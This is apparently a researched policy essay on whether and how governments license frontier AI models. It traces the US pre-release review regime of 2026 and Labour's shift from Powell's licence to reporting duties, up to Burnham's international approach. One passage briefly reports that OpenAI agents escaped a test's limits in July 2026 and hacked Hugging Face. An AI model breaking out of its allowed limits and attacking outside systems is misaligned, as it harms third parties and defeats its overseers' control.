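The US government began to control the release of advanced models in 2026 without a licensing law. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give officials access to such models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

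Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the company had to withdraw both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

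The think tank's article, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice, and Conner made the case again in the legal publication Lawfare in October. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the order as an involuntary licensing system.

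The description seems fair for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI asked, waited and launched when officials agreed. But the legal basis is weak. An article in Just Security argues that the government could not lawfully require permits unless an existing or new law gave it that power, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. The system depends on companies choosing not to test this in court, which is easier to understand after what happened to Anthropic.

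Anthropic, one of the market leaders, suffered the most that summer, which was not quite what critics of licensing had predicted. On the day of the order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) had warned that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, and Conner worries that a president could approve one company's model and delay a rival's for political or financial reasons. Two cases are not enough to show that this happened, but an official with unlimited discretion may be a greater threat to fair competition than an expensive application. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry wanted a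 return to the Biden administration's style of regulation.

British licensing is much more open than the Trump administration's framework for releasing AI models. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes its criteria and a register of licences. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it.

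In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because a British licensing body could not test an American model before release if the US government had forbidden the developer to share it.

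## What did Labour do with the idea?

Labour kept Powell's view that the law should bind the companies that develop the most advanced models. It dropped the licence within months, and by early December 2026 it had not passed the milder law it promised instead.

Starmer came closest to endorsing a licence on stage at London Tech Week on 13 June 2023. He said foundation models needed regulation, and he wanted an act of Parliament and "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort" instead of piecemeal rules for each sector. Morrison (2023), in *Keir Starmer wants to “speed up” pace of AI regulation*, added that this could include a licensing regime, but that is the reporter's statement, not a quotation, so it is weak evidence that Starmer wanted one. His own remarks are equally consistent with a licence or a much lighter law.

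Starmer expected AI to have a serious impact within 12 or 18 months, sooner than the five to seven years he thought others expected. He became prime minister almost 13 months later.

### Kyle's alternative to a licence

In September 2023 Starmer reshuffled his team, moving Powell from technology policy to shadow leader of the Commons and making Peter Kyle shadow DSIT secretary. By November Kyle had announced that Labour would regulate the developers of frontier AI. According to Dawood, developers would have to report to the government, test their models for safety and have enough security to limit the unintended spread of dangerous technology. Labour had not decided whether to create a new regulator or give more powers to an existing one.

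These measures did not include a licence, although an industry source said frontbenchers had discussed one. Kyle was also planning a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up regulators' decisions, for example on clinical trials. Labour would have found it awkward to propose a new kind of approval for AI when it thought existing approvals were too slow.

Kyle gave more detail in February 2024. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, an article by Deniston, Edwards and Bond for the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a statutory code with three main duties. Companies would have to tell the government if they planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability. They would also have to run safety tests with independent oversight and share the test data with the government.

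The difference between these duties and a licence matters most when a test goes badly. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under Kyle's plan, the company would already have told the government about the model and would then share the result. Officials could object, but nothing in the plan as Kyle described it would have let them forbid the release. A licensing law would stop the company from releasing the model until the authority agreed.

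Delays also have different effects under the two approaches. If officials take six months to read the test results, a company with a reporting duty can carry on, while a company waiting for a licence cannot. Reporting is therefore less burdensome for developers and gives officials less opportunity to hold back one company while its rival goes ahead. But it exposes the public to more of the risk when officials are slow or short of staff.

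Independent oversight would have brought Kyle's plan a little closer to a licence, because outsiders could catch a careless or dishonest test. But an overseer can confirm that a company ran a test properly without deciding whether the result is good enough.

There was a reasonable case for starting with reporting. A licensing authority needs to know which test results should disqualify a model, and that standard is hard to set without seeing many companies' results. But the duty to declare plans had the same practical problem as a licence to build, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

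Kyle's plan also had a different purpose from Powell's. She had talked mostly about bias, copyright and workers, while the duties in his plan dealt with safety and dangerous technology, concerns closer to the threats that Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, had described in June 2023.

By the general election campaign, a year after Powell had called for an "active, interventionist" government, Kyle was presenting the plan as a modest change. In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024, reported by Davies (2024) in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, he said Labour would require frontier developers to release their safety data. This would put into law standards that companies had already accepted in a voluntary code. Kyle did not want to disrupt the code, but wanted new companies to know that they had to meet it too. He would also put the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government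 had set up in 2023 to test models, on a statutory footing.

### The promised bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". "Binding regulation" could include a licence, but Kyle's explanations suggested that Labour meant reporting and testing. Limiting the rules to a handful of companies largely dealt with the worry about small businesses, since most of them would have no new duties.

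The Conservatives had moved in the same direction. According to Bird & Bird's lawyers, Sunak's government had said it would consider binding measures on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems in certain circumstances, but had no short-term plans for them. By the summer of 2024, the parties differed on frontier AI mainly in how soon they would legislate.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament, Starmer's government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It listed many bills but none on AI, which surprised some people because press reports had predicted one. Deniston and colleagues noted that the briefing papers did not explain the requirements, and suggested that ministers might not have had time to work out the detail.

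That was a fair excuse for a government less than two weeks old, but it does not explain the following year. On 25 June 2025 an MP asked when ministers would bring forward proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, a DSIT minister, replied that they would do so "as soon as we have" them, according to Westminster Brief, a site that publishes parliamentary transcripts. He gave no date or reason for the wait.

Licensing also came up in Bryant's exchange with the MP, but in a different sense. The MP did not want an AI law to impose a "statutory licensing model" on creative work, under which AI companies would get permission to use books, music or pictures, usually in return for payment. Powell had wanted developers to get permission from the state before building an AI model. A government could adopt either kind without the other.

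The comparison with nuclear power came up again that day when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for an AI safety agency in Britain modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bryant said the government was considering this, among other things. The international agency sets standards and inspects nuclear material, but each country licenses its own reactors, so a similar body for AI would not have decided which companies could build a model.

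Critics were also worried about what the bill would cover. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said the government was rumoured to have delayed its consultation on the bill into the new year. Ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the witness, who expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because developers replace their models often, so a law on future models would soon cover most of those in use. But Parliament would have to pass the law first, and while ministers delayed, companies kept releasing new models without any such duties.

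By about the end of 2025, ministers were no longer promising an AI bill. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of a Commons debate on AI safety, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said the DSIT secretary had given evidence the week before. The secretary had said she would legislate wherever there was a need, but had not committed to an AI bill. This case-by-case approach may still produce useful laws, but it was closer to the white paper than to Labour's manifesto.

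Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, asked for an AI bill with support from all parties. He complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company, and contrasted AI with the strict safety standards for medicines and aviation. Powell had also made the comparison with medicines in 2023. Mohamed was more concerned about extinction than she had been, and thanked campaigners from PauseAI for helping him prepare. He did not say whether the bill should include a licence.

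### Powell in government

Powell was leader of the House of Commons from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025, according to *The Rt Hon Lucy POWELL MP* (2026), a profile from the Austrian education ministry (BMBWF). The leader manages the government's business in the Commons and helps decide which bills go ahead and when, so Powell had some influence over the timing of an AI bill. However, she could not schedule a bill that DSIT had not written.

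Powell did speak about copyright, which in 2023 had been one of her reasons for wanting a regulator to examine models before release. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Powell* records her telling the Commons on 6 March 2025 that, under a long-standing principle of British copyright rules, creators get paid and have control over their work. She promised to keep MPs updated. She did not mention AI or a check on developers, but the leader of the Commons takes questions about every department's work and usually gives the government's existing position in a few sentences.

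Starmer sacked Powell in September 2025, and she became Labour's deputy leader the next month. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, brought her back into government as education secretary on 20 July 2026, as Chowen and Mellor (2026) report in *Lucy Powell appointed education secretary*.

Powell does not seem to have campaigned for AI licensing since 2023. She may have mentioned it in passing, since Beyond the Vote lists 2,281 contributions by her in this parliament alone. The lack of a campaign does not show that she has changed her mind, because none of her posts since September 2023 has put her in charge of AI policy, and ministers are expected to support the government's position in public.

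### Calls for a law in 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah raised the incident on 4 September in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering legal requirements.

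Onwurah also objected that Clifford had taken a senior lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Critics of licensing had worried about similar ties between companies and the officials who might regulate them.

Burnham had meanwhile abolished DSIT, the department that would have written the bill. Narayan's job was split between the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. On 11 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the government had still not settled where parts of the old department would go.

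Three days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argued that powerful developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often in a worse position to spot a fault. Powell had made a similar argument for checking the underlying model.

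The committee wanted Parliament to ban some uses of AI and create a single independent regulator. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also says that other systems with a high risk of harming human rights should need "prior approval". This is the closest proposal to Powell's licence in the British debate of 2026.

But prior approval would depend on the risk to human rights, while Powell's licence would have applied to anyone building a large language model. The committee's approach could therefore cover some harms that hers would have missed, such as AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, which the committee had heard about. A regulator could class such a system as high risk even if it contained no large language model. However, a developer could probably train a very powerful general-purpose model without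 approval if the regulator could not identify a particular threat to human rights beforehand.

The committee also found that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) still had no statutory power. Regulators could neither test systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks. More than two years after the election, the government had not kept Kyle's promise to put the institute on a statutory footing.

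A second committee, with a Labour chair and a Labour majority, looked more closely at frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law. Ministers have no legal right to examine a model. Developers do not have to report serious incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and the government has no power to halt a model's use. The committee also found too few controls on training and on how companies use new models internally before release.

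A law that filled all these gaps would come close to licensing, because a developer would have to show its evidence and the government could then stop the release. The main remaining difference is that the release would go ahead if officials did nothing, whereas under licensing it would not.

This difference matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The committee listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap, and the case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for such releases. But the committee acknowledged that most of the companies behind the most advanced models are American or Chinese, and outside Britain's jurisdiction.

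Some commentators wanted Burnham to go further than his predecessors. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argued that low public awareness had held back support for action in 2024, but that polls now found up to 89% in favour of regulation. He thought a bill could appeal to both Reform UK and Green voters. On this polling, a bill would probably be popular, but people can support "regulation" without preferring a licence to a reporting duty.

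### Burnham puts an international agreement first

At the United Nations in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and offered Britain as an honest broker. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At home, the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October.

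Burnham went into more detail on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and was one of the MPs asking the questions, published part of the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

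Burnham proposed four principles:

- people should control AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts should check how developers manage those risks
- AI should be a force for good and kept away from people who would misuse it

The second and third resemble Kyle's duties of 2024. None of the four requires permission in advance. The power to intervene could include a power to refuse a release, but Burnham did not say so. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asks companies to be transparent and responsible but does not mention a licence or an AI bill.

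Byrne questioned whether companies would cooperate, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought governments needed to step in. That is encouraging, but a company can support openness in general and still withhold a particular document, and under a voluntary system the government can't require the company to release it.

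When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before then. A bill that waited for this agreement would arrive more than three years after the King's Speech.

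He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, does not fully deal with AI. That bill sets security rules for essential services and data centres, so it could cover the data centre where a company trains a model and still not limit what the model can do.

Ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the human rights committee. Relying on those regulators was the central idea of the white paper that Powell had called defunct. Starmer had said in 2023 that regulating foundation models required "international leadership as well as leadership here", and his successor was now putting international leadership first.

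Burnham has a good reason to want an agreement, since most frontier developers are outside Britain. But an agreement without the United States would leave out many of the most important ones. Trump had shown little interest, so waiting for an agreement that includes the United States could take a long time.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham in an interview with the BBC. He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 7 December 2026). Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because Parliament could pass a law covering any company that offers a model in Britain.

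Reynolds's warning about access is more serious, but it counts more heavily against Powell's licence than against the reporting law that Kyle proposed in 2024. A developer would have much more reason to avoid Britain if it had to wait months for a licence than if it only had to hand over the results of tests it had already run.
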